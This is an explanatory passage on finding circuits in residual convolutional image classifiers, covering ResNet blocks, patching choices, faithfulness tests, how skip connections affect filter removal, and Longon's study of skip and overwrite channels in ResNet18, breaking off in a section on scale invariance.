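# Finding Circuits in Residual Convolutional Image Classifiers

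## Residual image classifiers and what a circuit in them is

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list. Residual convolutional networks, or ResNets, are a standard design. Their layers consist of small pattern detectors that scan the picture, and every few layers the network adds the result to a copy of those layers' input. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors on labelled pictures, so nobody decides what a given detector is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the detectors do. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a specified behaviour, such as labelling pictures of cats as cats.

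### Filters, channels and kernels

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. In CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, every image is 32 × 32 pixels, so it consists of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers.

A convolutional layer has a set of filters. Each filter is a small block of weights, often 3 × 3 pixels, that extends through all the grids of its input. The network slides the filter across the input and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, sums the products and adds a constant. The results form a new grid, the filter's channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Sixteen filters produce sixteen channels, and each filter in the next layer takes all sixteen as input. A layer with a stride of 2 moves its filters two pixels at a time, which halves the height and width of the channels.

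A kernel is the slice of a filter that applies to one input channel. A 3 × 3 filter with sixteen input channels therefore has sixteen kernels of nine weights each, and each kernel connects one earlier channel to one later channel.

Batch normalisation and a ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follow a convolution. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using its average and spread over a batch of training pictures, then applies a learned scale and shift. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Without a nonlinear function like this, a stack of convolutions could do no more than a single linear operation. At the end of the network, one or more linear layers combine the last channels into logits, which are raw scores, one per class. The network labels the picture with the class that has the highest logit.

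### The residual block

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNets because adding layers to a plain network could make it less accurate. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a plain 18-layer network mislabeled 27.94% of validation images, while a plain 34-layer network mislabeled 28.54%. Overfitting could not be the reason, because the deeper network also made more errors on its training images. Copying the shallow network and adding layers that pass their input through unchanged would produce a deeper network that does just as well, but training did not find one.

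The remedy was to make it easy for layers to pass their input through unchanged. Suppose the ideal output of a few layers is H(x), where x is their input. The layers learn the difference F(x) = H(x) − x instead of H(x) itself, and the network then adds x back. If the ideal output is the same as the input, training only has to push the weights towards zero. With this change, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for its 18-layer counterpart.

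The unit that results is the residual block:

output = ReLU(x + F(x))

The branch F usually consists of two convolutions with a ReLU between them. The skip connection carries x around the branch. The addition is channel by channel, so the fifth channel of the branch's output is added only to the fifth channel of the input. In ResNet18, the 18-layer ResNet that *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024) examines, the branch ends with batch normalisation, and there is no ReLU before the addition. F(x) can therefore be negative, so a branch can lower a channel of the stream as well as raise it.

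When x and F(x) have the same dimensions, the skip is an identity: it carries x as it is. Some blocks halve the height and width and double the number of channels, and there the two no longer line up. The usual answer is a projection skip, a convolution with 1 × 1 filters that brings x to the right shape:

output = ReLU(Wx + F(x))

where W stands for the projection's weights. He and colleagues also tried padding x with channels of zeros, which needs no weights. A projection mixes channels, so after one the fifth channel no longer has any special tie to the fifth channel before it.

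The residual stream is the running sum that the skip connections carry from block to block. In each channel, a block adds its branch's output to what earlier layers put there, then applies a ReLU to the sum.

### A small example: ResNet2b

Unlike most ResNets, ResNet2b is small enough to follow by hand. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched it for circuits. The network classifies CIFAR-10 images with one initial convolution, two residual blocks and two linear layers. All the filters in the table are 3 × 3.

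| Layer | Filters | Output (height × width × channels) | Kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 8 | 16 × 16 × 8 | 24 |
| Block 1, first convolution | 16 | 8 × 8 × 16 | 128 |
| Block 1, second convolution | 16 | 8 × 8 × 16 | 256 |
| Block 2, first convolution | 16 | 8 × 8 × 16 | 256 |
| Block 2, second convolution | 16 | 8 × 8 × 16 | 256 |
| Total | 72 | | 920 |

Each kernel count is the number of input channels times the number of filters (3 × 8 for the first row, 8 × 16 for the second). After block 2, the network flattens the 8 × 8 × 16 output into a list of 1,024 numbers. The first linear layer computes 100 values from this list, and the second computes ten logits from those values.

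The 72 filters that Hadad and colleagues use as components in their search do not include any for the skip around block 1. This skip has to turn 8 channels of 16 × 16 into 16 channels of 8 × 8, which an identity cannot do. A projection can, but it would need 16 filters of its own, and the total of 8 + 4 × 16 does not count them. The search therefore presumably leaves this path in place in every circuit it returns, however small.

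ResNet2b comes from a contest for software that proves statements about neural networks, described in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021). Many of the tools could handle only plain feedforward networks at the time, and one team proposed two small ResNets to push the others towards more general designs. For simplicity, the team left out batch normalisation and pooling (a step that shrinks channels by merging neighbouring values). They also trained the network adversarially, on pictures with pixels changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range in order to cause errors. ResNet2b labels 69.25% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 54.82% after an attack of that strength. Robustness here means stability under changed pixels, and it is a property of the whole network. Work on circuits also uses the word for stability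 under changes to the patching values, the set of example pictures, or the kind of picture.

ResNet2b is convenient for definitions and exact checks, but results on it are weaker evidence about the networks people deploy, which can be much larger. ResNet18 has 512 filters in each convolution of its last blocks, and the largest ImageNet model of He and colleagues has 152 layers.

### Origins in InceptionV1

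The idea of circuits in image models goes back to Olah, Cammarata and colleagues' *Zoom In* (2020), an essay about InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier without residual blocks. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks are built out of features, such as detectors for curves or floppy ears; weights connect features into circuits that people can read; and similar features and circuits appear in different models.

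Their simplest example is a pair of curve detectors tuned to the same orientation, one in an earlier layer and a more refined one in a later layer, linked by a 5 × 5 grid of weights. The strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later detector responds when the earlier one has fired at each point along such a curve. The group also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it works, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. This is unusually good evidence for a circuit because it tests the explanation as well as the choice of parts. They also reported that some neurons respond to unrelated things, in one case to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which is a problem for any circuit made of whole filters.

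Longon's reason for treating ResNets separately is that InceptionV1 has no residual stream and researchers had left other designs largely unexplored, so nobody knew how far findings from InceptionV1 carried over. In InceptionV1, a neuron's value comes from a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, and those weights account for it. A residual stream channel, however, contains a branch's output plus whatever the skip connection carried forward, possibly from several blocks earlier, so the weights of the last convolution explain only part of the channel's value.

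### The network as a graph

Olah and colleagues treated a circuit as something to inspect and understand. Later work automated the search for circuits, which required a stricter definition. This work represents the network as a computation graph G, whose edges show which node's output feeds into which other node, and defines a circuit C as a subgraph of G. According to Hadad and colleagues, what counts as a node depends on the architecture and on the level of detail the researcher picks. Work on residual classifiers uses three levels of detail.

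The most common choice is to treat channels as the components. A filter and the channel it produces are kept or removed together, so ResNet2b has 72 components and 2⁷² possible circuits, about 4.7 × 10²¹. That is too many to test even for this small network, so every practical method searches only a small part of that space.

A circuit whose connections are kernels shows which input channels each filter uses, as well as which filters matter. ResNet2b has 920 of these connections. A filter can stay in such a circuit when most of its kernels are removed, and two circuits with the same filters can have different connections.

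At the coarsest level, a circuit's edges are connections between blocks. In ResNet2b, the nodes are the first convolution, the two branches and the final linear layers. The skips let each node's output reach every later node, so the four nodes have six connections. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the same practice for transformers, the networks behind language models. Researchers draw edges between distant layers of a transformer because its residual stream is a plain sum. The analogy is looser for ResNets of the 2015 design, because the ReLU after each addition acts on the total, so the contributions of separate blocks do not stay cleanly separate.

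### Patching the rest

To test a circuit without the rest of the network, researchers overwrite the activations of the components outside it, which is known as patching. They cannot delete those components because the next layer requires a fixed number of channels. Hadad and colleagues write f_C(x | C̄ = α) for the output of the circuit C on image x, with everything outside the circuit (C̄) held at the values α.

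The simplest choice of α is zero. Using means over a set of pictures instead keeps the average level of each channel but erases what is specific to the current picture. A third option is to use the values that the same components produce on another picture. Conmy and colleagues prefer this option, citing the argument that zeros and means both push a network into states it would never reach on real inputs. If so, a circuit may pass or fail a test with zeros because of the unrealistic state they create. In a ResNet, a zero at the end of a branch also removes only the branch's contribution to the channel, while the skip connection still delivers its own.

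### Faithfulness, accuracy and sufficiency

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output matches the full network's output on the same input. Hadad and colleagues measure it on the logit of the true class k and accept a circuit if

|f_G(x)[k] − f_C(x)[k]| ≤ δ

where f_G is the full network and δ is a tolerance, 2.0 in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Other researchers bound the average squared difference, or compare the two sets of class probabilities.

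A circuit can pass this test and still label the picture incorrectly. Suppose the full network gives a picture of a cat a logit of 6 for "cat" and 5 for "dog". A circuit that returns 4.5 for "cat" and 5.5 for "dog" is within the tolerance on the cat logit but labels the picture a dog. A circuit that returns 9 and 2 fails the test, even though it labels the picture correctly and with more confidence than the full network.

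The two tests also differ because faithfulness compares the circuit with the network, mistakes included, rather than with the correct labels. ResNet2b mislabels about three in ten unaltered pictures. On those, a faithful circuit should repeat the mistake, which an accuracy test would count against it. Hadad and colleagues avoid this conflict by using only pictures that the network labels correctly.

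Many studies of classifiers instead report circuit-class accuracy, the share of a class's pictures that the network still labels correctly when only that class's circuit remains. This measure is easy to understand, but a circuit that labels every picture "cat" scores 100% on cats. High circuit-class accuracy therefore means little unless the circuit has also been tested on pictures of other classes.

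The choice of test can greatly change the size of the circuit found. Hadad and colleagues ran the same search under three criteria on a small network for handwritten digits, with 31 neurons and no convolutions or skip connections, and checked each circuit only on the given pictures. Circuits averaged 12.6 neurons when the true-class logit could change by no more than 2.0, 5.2 when the winning class only had to keep half its lead over the runner-up, and 25.6 when none of the ten logits could change by more than 4.0. The largest average is about five times the smallest, though the exact ratios mean little because the thresholds are not equivalent.

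Faithfulness and circuit-class accuracy both test sufficiency. A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when everything else is patched. It is necessary if patching the circuit, while the rest of the network runs as usual, destroys the behaviour. Neither property implies the other. If two filters both detect whiskers and the network needs only one of them to recognise cats, a circuit with the first filter can be sufficient, but with that circuit patched the network would still recognise cats through the second. A filter in the first convolution may be necessary for nearly every behaviour without being sufficient for any.

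Sufficiency alone is also too easy to achieve, because the full network is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself. Conmy and colleagues therefore judge a search method by whether it finds the parts that carry out the behaviour and whether it avoids parts that aren't involved. Circuit size is the usual proxy for the second criterion, but it is only meaningful relative to the size of the full network. For example, a circuit in ResNet2b with 2 filters from the first convolution and 4 from each of the other four keeps 18 of 72 filters, or 25%. If the 16 filters of a projection skip are also counted, and all of them stay, the circuit keeps 34 of 88, or 39%. Counted in kernels that connect one kept filter to another or to the input image, the same circuit keeps 62 of 920, just under 7%.

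## What a skip connection does to paths and to the removal of a filter

In a plain network, a filter can affect the output only through the next layer. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry the filter's contribution past later blocks. They keep delivering values to a channel even after a researcher removes the filter that writes to it. These two facts affect how many paths the network has, how many connections a search has to consider and what happens when a filter is removed.

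### Routes through two blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote a residual network out as a collection of paths, which they called the unraveled view. Take two blocks with identity skips and, for now, no ReLU after the addition. Let y₀ be the input to the first block, and let f₁ and f₂ be the two branches. Then

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

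y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁) = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

A plain chain of layers has one route for a signal. ResNet2b has two blocks and four routes: a signal can bypass both branches, pass through f₁ only, f₂ only, or both. Each additional block doubles the number, because every existing route can go either through the new branch or around it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ routes. ResNet18 has 8 blocks and 256 routes, and ResNet101 has 33 blocks and about 8.6 billion routes.

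The routes differ in length. In ResNet18, one route bypasses every branch, eight pass through a single branch, and 70 pass through exactly four. Most routes in a deep ResNet therefore pass through about half of its branches.

### Why the routes are not separate terms

The last equation has four routes but only three terms, because f₂ receives y₀ and f₁(y₀) already added together. If f₂ were linear, its output on the sum would equal its output on y₀ plus its output on f₁(y₀), and each route would have its own term. A ReLU prevents this. Suppose f₂(z) = ReLU(z − 2), and y₀ and f₁(y₀) are both 1.5. Then f₂ returns 0 on either value alone but 1 on their sum, 3, so neither route alone accounts for the output.

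The ReLU after each addition is a further obstacle. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, showed that with identity skips and nothing acting on the sum, the stream after L blocks is exactly

x_L = x₀ + F₀(x₀) + F₁(x₁) + … + F_{L−1}(x_{L−1})

"Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" calls the equation approximate for the original 2015 ResNet, which applies a ReLU after each addition. The equation also fails at projection skips, although an ImageNet ResNet has only three of those. The paper's revised block, known as pre-activation, moves the batch normalisation and the ReLU to the start of the branch, so the sum passes to the next block unchanged. This lowered the test error of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 6.61% to 6.37%.

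In a pre-activation network, the branch outputs add up, but each branch takes as input a sum that includes the outputs of all earlier branches. Removing an early block therefore changes the output of every later branch.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, worked out what this dependence looks like. They multiplied every branch by a small number λ and expanded the whole stack of blocks:

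R(z) = z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + …

The second sum runs over all pairs in which block i comes before block j, and F′ⱼ is the derivative of branch j, the rate at which its output changes with its input. The term for two branches is the change that branch i's output causes in branch j's output, not Fⱼ(Fᵢ(z)), branch j applied to the output of branch i, as a drawing of the routes suggests. The expansion is accurate for small λ, but an ordinary ResNet has λ = 1, where the higher terms can be large.

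Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how far real networks are from a sum of separate routes in *Do ResNets Route?*. They switched off branches in ImageNet-trained ResNets by multiplying the branch output by zero, always keeping the skip. For ResNet18, they ran all 256 combinations of active branches on each of 10,000 images. For ResNet34, which has 16 blocks, they ran all 65,536 combinations on each of 1,000 images. If each combination's logits were a separate contribution, adding or averaging them should roughly recover the full network's logits. The average gave the same top label as the full network on 0.6% of images for ResNet18 and 2.5% for ResNet34.

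They also measured how much groups of branches interact. For two branches, with v standing for the logit of the predicted class, the interaction is

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

which is zero if the two contributions simply add. Larger groups follow the same pattern of alternating signs. Yan and colleagues squared all these coefficients and totalled them by group size. In ResNet18, single branches made up less than 1% of the total, and the largest share went to groups of five. In ResNet34 the peak was at groups of ten.

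The position of the peaks is weaker evidence than it looks, because a coefficient for k branches combines 2ᵏ outputs and so tends to grow with k even if the outputs are unrelated. Replacing the 256 outputs with independent random numbers would produce a peak at groups of five and six, and the same replacement in ResNet34 would produce one at groups of eleven. The tiny share of single branches is good evidence that contributions do not add, but not that particular groups of five branches work together.

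### Deleting whole blocks

Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from trained networks without retraining them. They set the output of a block's branch to zero and left the skip in place, so the block passed on its input unchanged. Their main network was a pre-activation ResNet with 110 layers in 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10. Deleting any one block did not noticeably change the error, except for the blocks that shrink the channels, where the effect was modest. In a 15-layer VGG, which has no skips, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. A 200-layer ResNet with 66 blocks, trained on ImageNet, gave results similar to those of the CIFAR-10 ResNet, though deleting the blocks that shrink the channels had a larger effect.

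The unraveled view offers an explanation. Deleting a block from a ResNet cuts half the routes and leaves the other half intact, while a plain network loses its only route. As Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks, the error rose smoothly. With 10 of the 54 blocks deleted, about one route in a thousand remained and the error was around 20%, roughly three times the 6.10% reported for the full model. With 20 deleted, performance fell severely. The error also rose smoothly as they swapped the positions of more blocks. They compared this behavior to that of an ensemble, a set of separate models whose predictions are averaged, which loses accuracy gradually as models are removed. The comparison is loose because the routes of a ResNet share weights, unlike the models in an ordinary ensemble.

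Veit and colleagues also measured how much gradient different routes carry. Training uses the gradient to adjust each weight. It measures how the error would change if the weight changed, and the training program computes it backwards from the output. To measure the gradient along a route through k branches, they let it pass only through the branches of k randomly chosen blocks and the skips of the rest. The gradient reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially as k grew. They then multiplied the gradient for each k by the number of routes of that length, and found that almost all of the total came from routes through 5 to 17 branches. These make up only 0.45% of all routes, while more than 95% of routes pass through 19 to 35 branches.

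As a check, they trained a new network with a random 23 of the 54 blocks active in each batch, so that the routes it trained on were about as long as those that carry the gradient. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full model's 6.10%. Such a network can therefore be trained without long routes. This does not show that short routes alone produce the finished network's predictions, and the results of Yan and colleagues are evidence that they do not.

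Another, simpler explanation for why deletion does so little is that most branches add almost nothing to their input, so removing one changes little however many routes remain. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) measured the branches of a trained 110-layer ResNet with three stages of 18 blocks each, where a stage is a run of blocks whose channels have the same size. In every block after the first in each stage, the branch's output was tiny compared with its input.

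Shallower networks tolerate less disruption. *Adaptive ResNet Architecture for Distributed Inference in Resource-Constrained IoT Systems* (2023) reports that a ResNet50 with 94.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to unacceptable accuracy when more than two blocks were deleted. Yan and colleagues found that after they halved the output of every branch in ResNet18, only 5% of images kept their original label. Veit's results are therefore a poor guide to the networks with two or eight blocks that much circuit research uses.

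They are also averages over all ten classes. A block that hardly affects the overall error could still matter a lot for one class, and a circuit usually concerns one class. *BlockDrop* (2017) argues that the best set of blocks to drop also differs from one image to the next. Veit and colleagues found that the network tolerates missing blocks, using only zero as the patching value. They did not test whether this tolerance holds for other patching values, changed pixels or shifted images.

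### Removing the skips, and layers that the network bypasses

The reverse experiment keeps the branches and weakens the skips. He and colleagues (2016) trained 110-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with altered skips from the start. Without skips, the error stayed above 20%, which they recorded as a failure. Halving the skip signal while leaving the branch signal unchanged also failed. Putting 1 × 1 convolutions on every skip gave an error of 12.22%, compared with 6.61% for identity skips. Much of the damage comes from repeating the change in every block. After 54 blocks that each halve the skip signal, the part of the input that arrives by skips alone is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of its original strength.

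ResNet18 depends much less on its skips. In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) trained it on CIFAR-10 and reached 84.61% accuracy with skips and 79.05% without. They also treated the network as having four skips and disabled them in various combinations, with eight to ten training runs per combination. Keeping only the last skip lowered mean accuracy from 83.16% to 81.65%. None of the other eleven combinations differed clearly from the complete network.

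Their main interest was the receptive field, the square of input pixels that can influence one value in a channel. Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, compute it layer by layer:

r_l = r_{l−1} + (k_l − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

where k_l is the width of the filters in layer l. Two 3 × 3 layers with a stride of 1 have receptive fields of 3 and then 5 pixels. If the first layer has a stride of 2, the second reaches 7. ResNet18 in its ImageNet form ends at 413 pixels and ResNet34 at more than 800, but a CIFAR-10 picture is only 32 pixels wide. Once a layer's input already covers the whole picture, the layer cannot bring in any new part of it.

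Both papers look for the consequences with probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the activations of one layer. A probe's accuracy indicates how easily the label can be read from that layer. In ResNet18 without skips, probe accuracy stopped improving at the first layer whose input had a receptive field wider than the image, but with skips it kept improving past that layer. A skip does not enlarge the receptive field, so the stream contains values with small receptive fields alongside values with large ones. When Richter and Schöning's group calculated the receptive field along the path where it grows least, they predicted that accuracy would stop improving at a later layer, and in ResNet18 and ResNet34 it levelled off there.

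In the late layers of both networks, probe accuracy also fell abruptly at single layers and then recovered. In ResNet18 this happened at the second convolutions of blocks 6 and 8. Richter and his co-authors conclude that the network does not use these layers because the skip connections bypass them. The pattern matches one that Alain and Bengio (2016) reported in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they used probes to diagnose what they called a pathological skip connection.

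The probes don't fully support this conclusion. A branch computes a correction to its input, which need not contain enough information to identify the class. A branch that only helps tell cats from dogs would score badly on a ten-class probe but could still change the answer on many pictures. Deleting the branch and measuring the change in output would be a more direct test.

The network and the pictures are nevertheless mismatched. When Richter and Schöning's group removed the first two downsampling steps, which reduced the receptive fields by a factor of about four, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 84.61% to 91.95% and ResNet34's from 82.76% to 92.21%. In *Size Matters*, probes on the ResNet18 version designed for CIFAR-10 showed no bypassed layers. If an ImageNet-style ResNet18 has a small circuit on CIFAR-10, this may be because classifying such small pictures doesn't require its late layers,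 and a version suited to the pictures might have a larger circuit.

### What "removing a filter" means

If the skip delivers 3 and the branch adds −1 at one position in one channel of the stream, the block's output after the ReLU is 2. Zeroing the output of the branch filter gives ReLU(3 + 0) = 3, which raises the value by 1. Zeroing the channel after the addition gives 0, which lowers it by 2. A paper could describe either removal as zeroing the filter.

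Batch normalisation creates a third possibility. Suppose the filter's raw output here is 1, its stored average is 2, and the other settings leave the scale unchanged, so batch normalisation turns 1 into −1. If a researcher sets the filter's weights to zero but keeps the batch normalisation, the raw output becomes 0, the branch outputs −2, and the block outputs 1.

The difference carries over into the next block. Suppose the next branch takes this channel's value, subtracts 1, and writes the result back to the same channel.

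| What the researcher zeroes | Channel after this block | Output of the next branch | Channel after the next block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Output of the branch filter | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Weights only, batch normalisation kept | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel after the addition | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If a researcher zeroes the branch output, the next block receives the channel's old content without this filter's correction, and in this example it doubles the error. If the researcher instead zeroes the channel after the addition, the next block receives nothing from any earlier block through this channel. Later branches can still write to the channel, so if the next branch added 1 instead of subtracting 1, the channel would return to 1. To keep a channel at zero throughout a stage, a researcher has to zero it again after every addition.

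The two main choices, zeroing the branch output and zeroing the channel, can rank filters in opposite orders. If the skip delivers 3 and the branch adds 0, zeroing the branch output changes nothing, while zeroing the channel takes the value from 3 to 0. If the branch adds −5 instead, the sum is −2 and the ReLU sets the channel to 0. Zeroing the channel then changes nothing, but zeroing the branch output raises the channel to 3. Zeroing the branch output measures what one filter contributes in its own block, while zeroing the channel measures everything that reaches later blocks through it, including what earlier filters added. Longon's work on what individual ResNet18 channels carry depends on separating these contributions, and the choice of what to zero affects any study that certifies or compares circuits.

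The problem does not arise for filters in the first convolution of a branch. No skip joins there, so the filter's channel contains only its own output, and only the second convolution uses it. Work on pruning networks has long had to account for this difference. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) treats the first layers of ResNet34's blocks separately from the second layers and the identity skips. Physically deleting a filter from a second convolution also requires deleting the matching channel from the skip, because the two outputs are added channel by channel. Pruning the first layers reduced computation by 24% and lowered accuracy by about 1%. Pruning 20% of the filters in the second layers and skips of the third stage reduced computation by 7.5% and lowered accuracy by 0.75%.

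The choice of where to zero channels also changes what an empty circuit does. Suppose a circuit keeps the first convolution and the final layers but no filter in any block. If the researcher zeroes only branch outputs, the skips still carry the first convolution's channels to the final layers, and the logits still vary from picture to picture. If the researcher zeroes every channel after the addition, all pictures receive the same logits. A circuit with 25% of the filters therefore receives more signal from the rest of the network in the first case, and circuit sizes from two studies are comparable only if both zero channels at the same point.

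### Counting the connections

Circuits can also be made of connections, and skips add more of them. A network with n blocks has n + 2 nodes when drawn at the level of blocks, as ResNet2b was with its four nodes. A plain chain has n + 1 connections because each node joins only the next, while skips join every pair of nodes and bring the total to (n + 2)(n + 1)/2.

| Network | Blocks | Routes | Connections in a plain chain | Connections with skips |
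|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet2b | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| ResNet18 | 8 | 256 | 9 | 45 |
| ResNet34 | 16 | 65,536 | 17 | 153 |
| ResNet101 | 33 | about 8.6 billion | 34 | 595 |

The number of connections grows with the square of the depth, far more slowly than the number of routes, which is one reason searches work with connections rather than routes. Any subset of ResNet18's 45 connections is a possible circuit, so there are still 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, candidates, compared with 512 for a chain of the same length.

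These extra connections have no weights of their own, because a kernel in a later block applies to the whole sum in its input channel. In ResNet2b, each of the 256 kernels in block 2's first convolution receives both the output of block 1's branch and the input that the skip carried past it. Removing the kernel cuts both connections. To cut only one, a researcher has to subtract that connection's contribution from the input of block 2's branch and leave the stream otherwise unchanged.

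In a pre-activation network with identity skips, a researcher can subtract a branch's output directly from the stream because the stream is a plain sum. In the 2015 design, a ReLU follows the addition, so subtracting after it can give the wrong value. If the skip delivers 3 and the branch adds −5, the sum is −2 and the ReLU outputs 0. Subtracting −5 from that 0 gives 5, but the channel would have contained 3 without the branch. The researcher has to go back to the values before the ReLU and recompute, and when several blocks lie in between, the result depends on whether they are recomputed too.

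The count also depends on how the researcher draws the graph. *RMNet* (2021) describes a way to convert a ResNet into a plain chain of layers that computes the same function. It replaces each skip with extra filters inside the block. Each extra filter copies one input channel, using a weight of 1 at the centre of the kernel for that channel and zeros everywhere else. The converted network has only one route at the level of layers, but it has more filters, so a given set of the original filters is a smaller fraction of the total.

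## What the channels of ResNet18 carry past each block

Because identity skips keep each channel in the same position, researchers can follow one channel from block to block and check whether it still responds to the same thing.

### Early visualisations of refinement

Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017), in *Visualizing Residual Networks*, collected the nine validation pictures that most strongly activated a given channel after each block of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. For channel 1660 in the last stage, one of the nine pictures showed a tandem bicycle after the first block, six after the second, and all nine after the third. The number may have increased because the residual branch's own channel 1660 responded to bicycles with two seats in the second block and to spokes in the third.

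Not every channel changed this way. In the first stage, channel 79 hardly changed, while channel 210 had no recognisable subject after the first block and responded to parallel lines after the next two. Chu and colleagues concluded that skip connections make blocks refine features. Their evidence, from a university course project, is a visual reading of about ten channels, and they chose the tandem bicycle example because it was interesting. They also looked briefly at AlexNet, an older network without skip connections, and found few equally clear examples of refinement. That comparison is weak because AlexNet's channels do not line up from layer to layer, so they had to pair them by shared pictures.

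*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea on CIFAR-10. For each block, it compared the direction of the branch's output with the gradient of the loss, the error score that training minimises. The two pointed in broadly opposite directions in every block, most clearly in the later ones, so the branches moved the stream towards a lower loss. Each late block changed the stream only slightly, and many of the pictures it corrected were ones the network was already close to getting right. These results describe the stream as a whole, so they do not show what any one channel comes to represent.

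### From skip to overwrite

Longon (2024) placed each channel of an ImageNet-trained ResNet18 on a spectrum from "skip" to "overwrite". The block's output keeps the incoming feature in a skip channel, while the branch's feature replaces it in an overwrite channel. "Mix" channels fall between the two, and their output responds to both features.

The measure relies on feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image until it activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. Longon made such images for the value at the centre of each channel. X_I is the image that most activates the skip input, and X_B is the one that most activates the branch's output before the addition. If O is the block's output after the addition and the ReLU, the mix ratio is

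M = O(X_I) / O(X_B)

A high ratio indicates skip, a ratio near 1 indicates mix, and a low ratio indicates overwrite. Longon capped the ratio at 5 and assigned 5 to channels whose branch activation was negative. In the invented examples below, each sum is the skip input plus the branch.

| Kind of channel | Output for X_I | Output for X_B | Mix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 4 |
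| Mix | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 |
| Overwrite, input erased | 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0.1 |
| Overwrite, input outweighed | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 40 = 40 | 0.1 |

The last two rows have the same mix ratio, but only the upper one involves any erasing. In the bottom row, the input feature passes through at full strength, and the branch adds a new feature ten times stronger. A low mix ratio is therefore evidence that the branch dominates the channel, but not that the input feature is gone.

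ResNet18's eight blocks form four stages of two, which Longon numbers 1.0, 1.1, 2.0 and so on to 4.1. The study leaves out 1.0 because its input comes from a pooling layer for which feature visualisation often fails. Blocks 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 have projection skips, and overwrite channels dominate all three. Blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1 have identity skips and a more even spread. Block 4.1 also has an identity skip, but all 512 of its channels have a ratio below 0.25.

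Longon reports that nearly all the ratios in 4.1 are above zero, so some of the input feature usually remains. In the 4.1 channels with the highest ratios, the images for the input and the branch also look similar. The last block may therefore be strengthening existing features, which would be closer to the refinement that Chu's group described than to replacement.

### How the weights produce the spectrum

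The proposed mechanism for skip channels is that the branch has small weights and adds little. In blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, channels with higher mix ratios had smaller weights in the branch's second convolution and in the batch normalisation after it. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the correlation is partly built into the measure, because smaller weights tend to lower the branch's output, which lowers the denominator of the ratio.

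Longon considered whether overwriting might work by inhibition, with the branch outputting a negative number whenever the input's feature is present, as in the third row of the table. Many overwrite channels had negative branch activations when shown X_I, and in blocks 2.1 and 3.1 the branch activations of overwrite channels were significantly lower than those of skip channels. But many skip channels had negative activations too.

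A second test used ImageNet photographs that activated the skip input. If the branch erases the input, its output should fall as the input rises, and more so in overwrite channels. This held in 3.1 but not in 1.1 or 2.1. Longon drew no firm conclusion but suggested that overwriting may depend more on large branch weights, as in the bottom row of the table.

### The proposed circuit for scale invariance

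A dog close to the camera covers more pixels than the same dog far away, and a classifier should label both "dog". A channel is scale invariant if it responds about equally to a pattern at different sizes. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that InceptionV1 has many detectors for the same pattern at different sizes, with the small versions usually in earlier layers. For example, it has circle detectors across a wide range of sizes.

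In a plain chain of layers, a filter cannot directly combine a small-circle detector from an early layer with a large-circle detector from a later one, but a skip connection can carry the early detector's output forward to the point where the later one writes its own. Longon proposes that ResNet18 does this in three steps:

1. The skip input of a channel responds to a small version of a pattern, such as a thin cylinder.
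2. The branch, whose filters cover a wider area of the picture, responds to a larger version of the pattern. In block 3.1, its two 3 × 3 convolutions widen the receptive field by 64 pixels.
3. The block adds the two, so the channel responds to the pattern at either size.

With invented numbers, the circuit might behave like this:

| Picture | Skip input | Branch | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cylinder (X_I) | 4 | −1 | 3 |
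| Large cylinder (X_B) | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| X_I enlarged | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, selected channels with two criteria:

ReLU(B(X_I)) < B(S(X_I))

2/3 < O(X_I) / O(X_B) < 3/2

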